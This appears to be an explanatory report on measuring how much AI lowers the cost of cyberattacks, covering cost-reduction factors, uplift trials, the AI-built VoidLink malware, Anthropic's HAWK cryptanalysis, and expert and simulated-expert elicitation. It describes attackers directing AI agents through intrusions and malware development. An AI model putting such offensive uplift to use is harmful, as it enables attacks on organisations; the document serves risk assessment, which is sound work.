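# Estimating How Much AI Assistance Reduces the Cost of Attacks

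## What does it mean to say that AI makes an attack cheaper?

To carry out a cyberattack, someone has to study the target, find a weakness, write or buy software that exploits it, and stay unnoticed long enough to steal or destroy something. This takes time, skill and money. Security companies now report that AI makes attacks cheaper, and AI developers discuss the same possibility in their safety frameworks, which state how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards. Some of these statements include numbers. For example, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer Magic set one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

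Specialists divide an attack into an ordered series of steps, called an attack chain, that runs from a first look at the target to the final objective. A widely used version from the American defence company Lockheed Martin has seven steps: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious software), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (communicating with the machines under attack) and actions on objectives, such as copying files. Some steps cost more than others, and a step is a bottleneck if its cost or difficulty limits who can carry out the whole attack.

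### The bill and the factor

The cost of an attack has the same form as the cost of any other project:

**attacker cost = people × hours per person × hourly wage + tools + computing + infrastructure**

Tools include any attack software the attacker buys. Computing includes what the attacker pays to use an AI model, and infrastructure means the servers, internet addresses and accounts from which the attack runs. Failed attempts also count, so if one try in four works, a success costs as much as four tries.

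*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) estimates costs in roughly this way. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take for a median-skilled expert at the company to repeat each phase of thirteen famous attacks without AI. The experts answered in human-days and direct expenses, and the researchers converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year.

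The cost-reduction factor is the cost of an attack without AI divided by the cost of getting the same result with AI. If an attack used to cost $10,000 and now costs $5,000, the factor is 2 and the saving is 50%. If it now costs $1,000, the factor is 10 and the saving is 90%. In general, the saving equals 1 − 1/factor, so large factors can differ widely even when the percentage savings are close. A 95% saving is a factor of 20, so an attacker on a fixed budget can afford twice as many attacks as with a 90% saving.

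Few criminals earn as much as Google employees, and the wage assumed for an attacker can change both the estimated cost of an attack and the factor by which AI reduces it. Suppose AI cuts a job from 100 hours to 10, and running the model costs $200. At $500,000 a year, or about $240 an hour, the cost falls from $24,000 to $2,600, a factor of about 9. At $20 an hour, it falls from $2,000 to $400, a factor of 5. The wage has no effect on the factor only when labour is the only cost and the same kind of person does the work with and without AI.

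How much AI saves an attacker can depend on what the attacker has already paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) gives the example of a $500,000 exploit for the Chrome browser. It points out that a state with a large stock of such capabilities pays far less than that for one more attack, because it can reuse what it has built many times. An AI model that makes exploits cheap to develop therefore saves a newcomer a great deal but may save that state very little on its next operation.

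### Days, hours and people

Claims about cheaper attacks often take the form "one person in a week instead of a team in months", as they did for the VoidLink malware. The phrase mixes head count with calendar time (how long the job takes from start to finish) and omits the total hours worked, which labour cost depends on.

Head count and calendar time are not enough to calculate how much labour was saved. Suppose a team of ten takes thirteen weeks to do a job that a lone developer does in one. If everyone works 40 hours a week, the team puts in 5,200 hours and the developer 40, so the labour falls by a factor of 130. If each team member instead spends eight hours a week on the project and the lone developer works 80 hours that week, the team puts in 1,040 hours and the factor is only 13.

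The quantities can also change independently. An attacker who leaves an AI system running every night for a month may save a lot of labour but no calendar time. An attacker who splits the work among more people finishes sooner but usually uses more hours of labour in total, because the people have to coordinate. Calendar time matters in its own right when a software maker is about to fix the vulnerability the attack depends on.

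*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a RAND scale from Nevo's report that lists attackers' head count, expertise, time and budget separately. The lowest of its five classes is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The next is also one person, but a broadly capable one with several weeks, ten times the budget (up to $10,000) and some infrastructure already in place. Above that come ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and the top class is a thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion.

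That scale lists skill as a separate item, which makes sense because a wage measures what an expert's time costs someone who can hire the expert, and many would-be attackers cannot. *Offense at Scale*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive ability, calls this limit "attacker scarcity". Its example is a software company of 50 people that faces little risk of an expert intrusion, mainly because the few attackers who could manage one have more valuable targets.

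A cost factor can miss this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an attack needs 400 hours of ordinary work at $50 an hour and 10 hours of a specialist's work at $300 an hour, for a total of $23,000. If an AI model can do the specialist's part for almost nothing, the total falls to about $20,000. The cost falls by a factor of only 1.15, but anyone with $20,000 can now carry out the attack without a specialist. If the cost per target falls too, the number of worthwhile targets also grows. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that many organisations that were previously not worth an attacker's time will become viable targets.

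### Four things to specify

A cost-reduction factor means little until whoever gives it has stated the task, the attacker's skill, the baseline and the standard of success.

A trial that Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran at RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, illustrates the effect of task and skill. It used 157 people and models from 2025 to measure uplift, the improvement in the success rate, speed or quality of a person's work that access to AI causes. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times. Most of these differences were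 not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence for the effect. Jackson and colleagues complain that readers of safety frameworks often cannot tell whether a threshold is based on a novice or an expert.

The baseline is what the same attacker would have spent and achieved without the AI under assessment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) starts from attackers who use little or no AI. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a comparison group with only web search. Other possible baselines, from GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, are the models available in some earlier year and the company's own previous model. No baseline is neutral, because "it's always relative to something",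 as one of the 16 researchers interviewed about uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) said. For example, programmers already had autocomplete before they had AI assistants.

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large total fall in cost. If three successive models each halve the cost of an attack, each comparison shows a factor of 2, but the cost has fallen by a factor of 8 since before the first of them. Paskov and colleagues and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) both compare this to the boiling frog. Comparison with existing models is still useful for decisions about a single release, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends it for that purpose, but warns that it should never be the only comparison.

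The RAND trial and *Script Kiddie Uplift* use different standards of success. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at tasks that experts had divided into steps. Participants who had code from AI models got 0.88 of a step further on average than those who had only the internet. That is an improvement, but an attacker who gets one step further and then stops has still stolen nothing, so a gain in steps can't be compared directly with a gain in completed attacks.

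An invented example shows how much these choices matter. The task is to copy a marked file from a small company's network. Infrastructure costs $500 in every case. The AI is the same model throughout and costs $200 to run. The professional's time is worth $100 an hour and the novice's is worth $25.

| Attacker | Baseline | Success means | Cost without this AI | Cost with it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
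| Professional | Last year's model | File copied, no alarm | 95 hours, $10,000 | 43 hours, $5,000 | 2 |
| Professional | Web search, no AI | File copied, no alarm | 245 hours, $25,000 | 43 hours, $5,000 | 5 |
| Novice | Web search, no AI | File copied, alarm or not | 780 hours, $20,000 | 12 hours, $1,000 | 20 |

The top two rows differ only in their baseline. The novice's row has a different attacker and a lower standard. Most of the 780 hours go on learning, which the AI makes largely unnecessary, and no time goes on staying hidden. A press release could truthfully quote any of the three factors. The largest is for the clumsiest attack, even though the novice saves slightly less money than the professional does when measured against the same baseline ($19,000 rather than $20,000). All the figures would change again if the file were on a well-defended network, and there might be no figure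 for the novice.

### Helping a person, replacing a person

In the RAND trial, people did the work and AI helped them. Researchers can also give the whole task to an agent, an AI model that uses tools in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The usual test is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a security exercise in which participants must retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed their agent thirty commands per challenge and counted an attempt as a success if the agent retrieved the flag.

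A person with an AI assistant still has to put in most of the hours, including those lost when the assistant refuses a request or gives misleading answers. With an agent, people spend time only on setup and supervision, and computing charges and failed runs make up more of the total cost. Real operations fall between these two arrangements. Jackson and colleagues contrast two cases that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025: a criminal with limited skills who directed an AI coding agent against 17 organisations, and a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. That percentage is a share of operations, not of hours or cost, and the part left to people may well be the expensive part. If human hours had also fallen by 80–90% and nothing else had cost anything, the cost would have fallen by a factor of 5 to 10.

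Researchers also classify what the attacker gets for the money. Rodriguez and colleagues call it throughput uplift when AI increases the speed and scale of attacks, and capability uplift when it enables more people to launch sophisticated ones. Murray and colleagues instead distinguish between more attacks, a better chance of success per attack, and larger or better-defended victims.

In a campaign that Amazon described in February 2026, AI mostly increased the attackers' throughput. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) reports that a small group, or possibly one person, used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in five weeks by exploiting simple passwords and similar lapses. When the intruders met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one. Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances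 in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers attributed the advantage to efficiency and scale rather than deeper technical skill. A cost-reduction factor is, at least in principle, the right kind of number for a case like this, where AI makes an existing attack cheaper.

A cost ratio works badly for an attack that was previously out of reach. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents running on models from early 2026 solved each challenge from the RAND trial in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real security knowledge. Almost none of the trial's participants had solved the harder challenges, even with 2025 chatbots and eight hours to work, so there is no baseline cost to divide by. One could use the price of hiring a professional instead. If that were $2,000,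 the factor would be at least 100, but it would describe a saving for people who could already have hired one. It would leave out the ability to carry out the attack, which is what a novice who couldn't hire a professional has gained.

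## What can a single reported case show?

Claims that AI makes attacks cheaper often start from one incident. VoidLink is a good case to examine because its developer accidentally left behind unusually detailed records.

VoidLink is a malware framework, a set of programs for controlling computers after a break-in, that targets Linux servers in the cloud. The security company Check Point first described it on 13 January 2026 in *Unveiling VoidLink* (Check Point Research, 2026). The company's researchers had seen no infections, and the code looked to them like the work of developers who knew several programming languages and operating system internals expertly. A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded instead that one person had probably directed an AI model that wrote almost all of the code, and had a working version in under a week.

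### Where "under a week" comes from

The researchers changed their minds because the developer had left a server directory open to anyone. It held source code, planning documents and files generated by TRAE, a programming environment with a built-in AI agent. The earliest plan is timestamped 27 November 2025. A test file from 4 December indicates that VoidLink already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. By then someone had uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which supports the date independently of the developer's files.

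The researchers then tried to repeat the process by giving the leaked specifications to an AI model in the same programming environment and having it build the framework stage by stage. The resulting code resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. This is good evidence that a model could have written most of VoidLink, but it does not measure the developer's labour. The researchers started from finished specifications, so they skipped the design work, and they note that testing, integration and refinement of the specifications still require a person. They did not report how much time or money their run took.

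It is less clear when the work began. The developer gave the AI agent a small existing codebase and apparently a file of design ideas, and nobody knows how long those took to prepare. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, reported VoidLink victims from as early as September 2025. It judged that the attackers were then using version 1.0 and that the leaked plans were for version 2.0. If so, the developer spent the widely reported week rebuilding something that already worked. Check Point told The Hacker News (2026) that it had seen no evidence of use in September and could not verify activity outside its own data.

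Other accounts give longer development times. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Linux Malware Was Built Using an AI Agent, Researchers Reveal* puts it at four weeks, and Cisco Talos refers to a reported timeline of around two months. Talos thinks even two months would be hard for a small team to match without AI.

### A plan that nobody carried out

The estimate of how long the project would take human developers is much weaker. It comes from the schedule in the leaked plan, which divides the work among three teams called Core, Arsenal and Backend, each using a different programming language. Check Point concluded that an AI model wrote this plan and that the developer then used it as instructions for the AI agent. The schedule is therefore a model's guess about how long such a project should take, and no human team ever worked to it.

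The guess also varies between accounts. Check Point Research describes the earliest plan as covering 20 weeks and the whole project as a 30-week effort, while Techzine gives 16 to 30 weeks. By March the caveat had disappeared. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) states that VoidLink would normally have been "a 30-week engineering effort across three teams", which makes an AI-written plan the baseline for measuring how much time AI saved.

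Check Point gives no team sizes, so estimating a labour factor means assuming them. The table below does this for four baselines, on the assumptions that one person did the AI-assisted work full time, everyone earns the same wage, and the AI subscription cost nothing.

| Assumed work without AI | Person-weeks | Factor if the work with AI took 1 week | If it took 4 weeks | If it took 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
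| One skilled developer, 10 weeks, reusing existing tools | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Three teams of one, 20 weeks | 60 | 60 | 15 | 7 |
| Three teams of three, 20 weeks | 180 | 180 | 45 | 20 |
| Three teams of five, 30 weeks | 450 | 450 | 113 | 50 |

Even if the one-week figure is correct, the factor ranges from 10 to 450. If the developer worked 80 hours that week, every number in that column halves. Doubts about the start date widen the range further, and at its low end AI saved almost nothing.

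One reported case gives some reason to favour the lower part of the table. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes using AI models to build software for three new cryptographic schemes in one to two weeks each, and estimates that the work would have taken five times as long without them. This is one expert's judgement of his own project, and people often misjudge how much time AI saves them. But he did the work himself and has experience of doing such work without AI.

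Code length gives another estimate of the human effort, and a much larger one. COCOMO, a standard formula in software engineering, converts lines of code into months of work:

**effort in person-months = a × (lines of code ÷ 1,000)^b**

*Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (2026) applies COCOMO to malware with a = 2.4 and b = 1.05. With those constants, the estimate for 88,000 lines is about 264 person-months, or 22 years of one person's work, which is more than 1,000 times as long as a single week. *MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used COCOMO on 6,032 malware programs and found an average of 5,721 lines and about 17 person-months per program.

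The result is large even with the constants from *The MalSource Dataset* (2018), which chose COCOMO's lowest coefficients to get a conservative estimate. The problem is the formula, which comes from data on ordinary software projects, where people had to write the code and each extra line took them time. An AI model can produce extra lines with almost no extra effort, so a program's length is no longer a good measure of the work behind it. Nor was length ever a good measure of a program's value. A person without AI might have written a much shorter program that did the same job, or adapted an existing one.

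### What the code reveals about the developer

The plan and the week may have led to different results, since the AI-written plan presumably ran to a finished product, whereas the week produced a first working version. Check Point Research lists one plugin that does nothing and another that would not work because the developer had compiled it for the wrong operating system. In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing found that the start-up routine's numbered phases skip 7 and use 5 twice, and that the developer had left debugging messages in the program. Downing took these as signs that nobody had reviewed the code closely, but still judged VoidLink fully functional.

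Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* examined a separate leak, which contained the development history of VoidLink's rootkit, the part that hides the malware from administrators. The files included at least four generations of the rootkit and ten successive versions of a component that conceals network connections. The leak also contained builds for specific Linux versions, which the analysts took as evidence of testing on real machines. They found many traces of AI in the code but concluded that it was "clearly not a pure LLM creation". They thought it most likely that a person set the requirements and tested the results while the model wrote the code and fixed errors.

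Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) came out before Check Point reported the leak, so it had to rely on the malware itself. It put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80% and attributed the architecture and security expertise to a skilled developer. VoidLink's true factor, whatever it is, therefore probably applies to skilled developers. Elastic's analysts suggest that someone who understands the concepts but cannot program an operating system kernel could now build such a rootkit by working back and forth with a model. VoidLink is poor evidence for this claim if its developer already had the expertise, though the claim may still be true.

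### A known price without a baseline

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers can at least record what the AI cost. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message or website is authentic). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and nobody had yet deployed it. An Anthropic researcher and the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours. Using the model cost an estimated $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic announced the result.

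Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that this attack's code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone can check that it recovers the keys. The VoidLink story, by contrast, depends on how investigators interpret leaked files.

The $100,000 leaves out the researchers' time. A week of one researcher's time would add about $10,000 at the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues used for Google's experts. Checking a result can cost far more. In the same project, the model found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used encryption standard, again for about $100,000. Anthropic reports that its researchers then spent several hundred hours writing up the result and learning enough cryptography to validate it. At the same salary, 300 hours would cost about $72,000.

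There is no human baseline for HAWK. Anthropic notes that the scheme had survived two years of expert review, but that is calendar time and can't be compared with the model's 60 hours, because nobody knows how many hours the reviewers worked. Their research also produced much of what the model needed. According to Saarinen, the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients of the attack well. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (Leiden University, 2026) reports that Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said three or four earlier attacks had come very close. His colleague Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thought only "one modest step" was missing. Ducas added that a human reached similar results later that week.

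But people had been looking for that step and had not found it. Saarinen quotes a message from Cong Ling, whose team had proposed two other lines of attack on HAWK, saying that AI had outpaced the team in both cases.

These accounts allow very different estimates of how much AI reduced the cost. Suppose the cost with AI was $110,000, including the researcher's week. If a specialist could have finished the attack in another month, that work would have cost about $42,000, and AI was more than twice as expensive. If the remaining work would have taken people ten years in total, it would have cost $5 million, about 45 times as much as with AI. The $100,000 figure also comes from one project with one model, so it is not a standard price for such an attack. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route using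 GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's account also gives a far larger number. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. This is the reduction in the work of running the attack once someone has discovered it, and anyone who reads the paper benefits from it, with or without AI. It doesn't measure how much cheaper AI made the discovery.

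### Which cases come to light

Without the open directory, people might still think a team had built VoidLink. Check Point Research calls what it saw "a visibility we almost never get" and asks how many other sophisticated frameworks people have built with AI without leaving a trace. More careful developers may be saving as much or more by using AI, and investigators would have no way to tell.

Failures are even harder to see. Someone who spends three weeks trying to build malware with an AI model and then gives up leaves nothing for a security company to analyse. Suppose 20 developers use AI to build something that would take each of them ten weeks without it. Two finish in one week each, and the other 18 struggle with faulty code and take eight weeks each. Anyone who hears only about the two fast developers will put the factor at 10. For the whole group, the factor is 200 weeks divided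 by 146, or about 1.4.

The companies that publish these cases also have something to sell. Sysdig says in its analysis of VoidLink that its own product detects the malware, and Ontinue sells a service that monitors customers' systems for attacks. Anthropic sells access to the models whose abilities it reports. None of this makes their findings false, and Cisco Talos published evidence that complicated Check Point's timeline even though both companies sell security products. But dramatic cases bring better publicity, so companies have a reason to choose them and to describe them in dramatic terms.

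Researchers without a product to sell have found less disruption. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and finds little evidence that AI was helping people overcome a lack of skill. In coding, people who were already skilled got most of the benefit, while beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than AI coding tools. The clearest effects were in areas that criminals had already automated, such as social media bots and search-engine fraud.

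Forum posts are a selective source too. The study excluded state hackers and serious organised crime, and Check Point Research argues that the most capable users of AI leave far fewer traces on open forums. The forum study and the VoidLink report may therefore differ partly because they cover different people.

### Collections of cases

A large set of cases can show which parts of an attack people use AI for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Of these accounts, 574 (69%) had used AI to develop capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which is spreading from one machine to others inside a network. VoidLink fits the common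 pattern. Its developer used AI to build the tool, and Cisco Talos saw no sign that the people deploying it used AI in their operations.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score combines the attacker's intent and skill, the model's ability to enable the harm, and the actual or potential damage, but it does not measure hours or money saved. The counts of techniques also don't distinguish a request for a script the attacker could have downloaded in a minute from a request for a program they could never have written.

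The size of the collection does not remove the selection problem either. Anthropic could include only accounts it had caught, and the analysts kept those with enough detail to classify. Another thousand accounts chosen the same way would make the percentages more precise, but the percentages would still describe only the attackers Anthropic catches.

A single case that others can check, however unusual, is enough for decisions that depend only on whether something can be done. The HAWK result proves that someone who is not a specialist in the field can use a 2026 model to find, for roughly $100,000 in model use, a serious weakness that two years of expert review had missed. Estimating an average saving also requires knowing how many attempts failed and what comparable people would have spent without AI, and the records of a successful attack contain neither.

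## How are experts asked for cost estimates, and how accurate are they?

When nobody knows what an attack would have cost without AI, researchers can ask people who do similar work for a living. In expert elicitation, researchers follow a set procedure to collect numerical estimates from specialists and record how uncertain each one is. Google DeepMind and SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks, have both used this method for cyberattacks. DeepMind asked experts what each phase of an attack costs, while SaferAI asked how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

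### Pricing famous attacks

For Rodriguez and colleagues, Google's experts estimated the cost of thirteen attacks dating from 2010 or later. These include the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the theft of customer data from Marriott. The researchers chose attacks that caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, large economic damage or state-level espionage. They described in detail what the attacker did and achieved in each phase of the Lockheed Martin kill chain.

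Each of the ten experts assessed two attacks. They estimated ranges for the human-days and direct spending in each phase, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They also estimated the least that a sophisticated adversary might need, so that the results would not simply reproduce the original attacker's mistakes.

For seven of the attacks, two experts estimated the costs, then read each other's estimates and reasoning and could revise their own. For six others, one expert made the estimates and a second commented on them anonymously. The researchers called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

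| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

With so few attacks, one estimate can dominate an average. The average cost of actions on objectives, the final phase of an attack, falls from $525,000 to $16,500 without SolarWinds, a spying campaign that reached its victims through an update to widely used network software. At most two people supplied the SolarWinds estimate. They may well be right that the phase was expensive, because the intruders spent months inside many organisations, but $525,000 is a poor guide to what the phase typically costs.

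The experts also knew how each attack had turned out. Someone with a full description of Stuxnet can estimate the cost of the steps that worked, but its makers also paid for ideas that failed. The estimates may therefore be too low, and they may leave out the trial and error where AI could save the most.

These figures cover only the cost without AI. Calculating a cost-reduction factor also requires an estimate of how much of each phase AI could take over. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes this second step. The company reviewed ten or more of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, each with one or two specialists who estimated the cost of each phase. For the share that AI could foreseeably automate, a footnote gives only the words "we estimated", so it is unclear how much the specialists contributed or how the estimate was made.

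That share matters more than the cost does. Suppose weaponization costs $206,700 and the AI itself is free. The factor is 10 if AI automates 90% of the phase and 20 if it automates 95%, and few people could say with confidence which will happen. An error in the $206,700 would not change the factor, but it would change which phases count as bottlenecks and how much each contributes to the saving on a whole attack.

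### Nine experts, fifty questions

SaferAI asked about AI directly and used a more elaborate procedure, a version of the Delphi process. In this process, experts make estimates alone, see each other's estimates and reasons, and then revise their own. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The panel worked on one of the project's nine risk models, which covered a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business by a group in the middle of RAND's five-class scale.

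The questions linked real attacks to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. An expert might read a description of a hacking exercise and have to assume it was the hardest one a model could solve reliably. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines "reliably" as more than nine times out of ten. The expert then estimated the probability that a criminal group with full access to that model would complete a given step of the attack. The researchers encouraged experts to consider what else such a model could probably do, beyond the skills in that exercise.

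The experts estimated ten quantities in the model, each at five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates per round. For each estimate, they gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lay within the range. They also wrote down their reasons. Between rounds, they met online to discuss their disagreements, led by experienced forecasters, but did not have to reach a consensus. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

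None of the 50 answers is a cost. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because a cost estimate has to combine time, money and knowledge in one unit. But a change in the chance of success implies a change in the cost per success. If an attempt costs $5,000 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $50,000 on average. If AI raises the success rate to one in five at the same cost per attempt, each success costs $25,000, half as much.

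The panel disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Probability estimates varied less, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A few very high estimates had a large effect on the total. In the combined results, the average increase in risk was higher than the middle half of the estimates.

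Murray and colleagues also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied across experts from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts therefore gave narrow ranges even when their views were unusual. The experts differed in how they expressed uncertainty, but these correlations cannot show who was right.

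Two answers look like mistakes or misunderstandings. One expert gave an AI-assisted value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. In a panel of nine, each of these experts has 11% of the weight.

### Three false numbers

Before asking about AI, SaferAI had to estimate how often each step succeeds without it. The team drew these baseline estimates from published data and case studies, and an expert then reviewed them. To test whether such a review would catch errors, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities in one model, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the model to a reviewer. They told him that it might contain false values, but not how many or where.

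| Step of the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | A little high; suggested 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Did not expect this step to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer questioned all three false values and correctly judged whether each was too high or too low. The researchers conclude that the process works as planned, but the evidence is thin. The test used only one reviewer and three false values, and he had received a warning that ordinary reviewers do not get. That warning might have led him to object to many of the nine genuine estimates as well, but the published log covers only the three false ones. The test also assumes that the original numbers were roughly correct, although the team noted for all three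 that the source material was weak.

His reply about running malicious code also raises the problem of anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. The original figure was 50%, but the reviewer was shown 85% and suggested 60%. That may have been his own view, or he might have said 50% or less if he had not seen the false figure first. A second reviewer who saw the unaltered version could have helped show which was true. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that giving reviewers a finished model may bias their judgement towards it, and suggest having several experts build models independently, which would cost more.

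### Simulated experts

Nine people took weeks or months to complete one model, so for the other eight the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One of these, for example, leads simulated attacks on large companies. One human expert then checked all the resulting estimates for implausible values.

The team could compare people with simulations only on the small-business ransomware model. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound because the model multiplies the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per attack. If the simulated experts gave half the human figure for each of the three quantities, their total would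 be one eighth as large. In the actual comparison, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but all five were the same language model, so their agreement means little. Their answers were also less internally consistent than the humans' answers. They sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less than a weaker one, even though they had been told that the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could.

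In two of the eight models that relied on simulation, the best AI of late 2025 surprisingly reduced the expected harm. One model covered spying by the most capable states, and the other covered ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That may be so, but Murray and colleagues also found a technical cause. The baselines had wide, lopsided ranges, which raised their averages, and the simulated experts often replaced these ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. The average could then fall even if the best guess hardly changed.

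In other checks of the method, the team found that estimates from two benchmarks of similar abilities differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, and in an earlier test the simulated answers closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. These checks show some consistency, but the team did not compare any estimate with what actually happened in any of them. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

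### Can people tell how much time AI saves them?

Both procedures ask specialists to imagine work they have not done. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, tested whether people do better when they judge work they have just finished. In its trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI on each task.

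Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Their later estimate implies a cost-reduction factor of 1.25 for labour, about 1.5 times the actual factor of about 0.84.

An error of that size matters most when the saving is small, because it can make a loss look like a gain. Saarinen estimated that AI made his cryptographic programming five times as fast, and the same proportional correction would still leave it more than three times as fast. But the error need not be proportionally the same in other settings. The trial covered experts working on familiar code with tools from early 2025, and the error could be larger or smaller for someone learning an unfamiliar skill, or for a tool that does the whole job.

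METR's later results suggest that the 19% slowdown in the original trial is out of date as a measure of AI's effect. In February 2026, METR reported that programmers from that trial who took part again needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less. METR thought both figures probably understated the benefit, because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld tasks on which they expected it to help most. The original trial is still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

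Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) checked such judgements another way in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Participants timed themselves and guessed how long they would have taken in the other condition. If people judge savings well, the guesses AI users made about working without AI should roughly match the times of those who worked without it, and vice versa.

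The researchers publish a chart of these comparisons for each set of tasks, but draw no overall conclusion about how accurate the guesses were. The times would be hard to interpret anyway, because participants could stop when they felt they were no longer making progress. A short time might mean that they solved the task quickly or that they gave up early.

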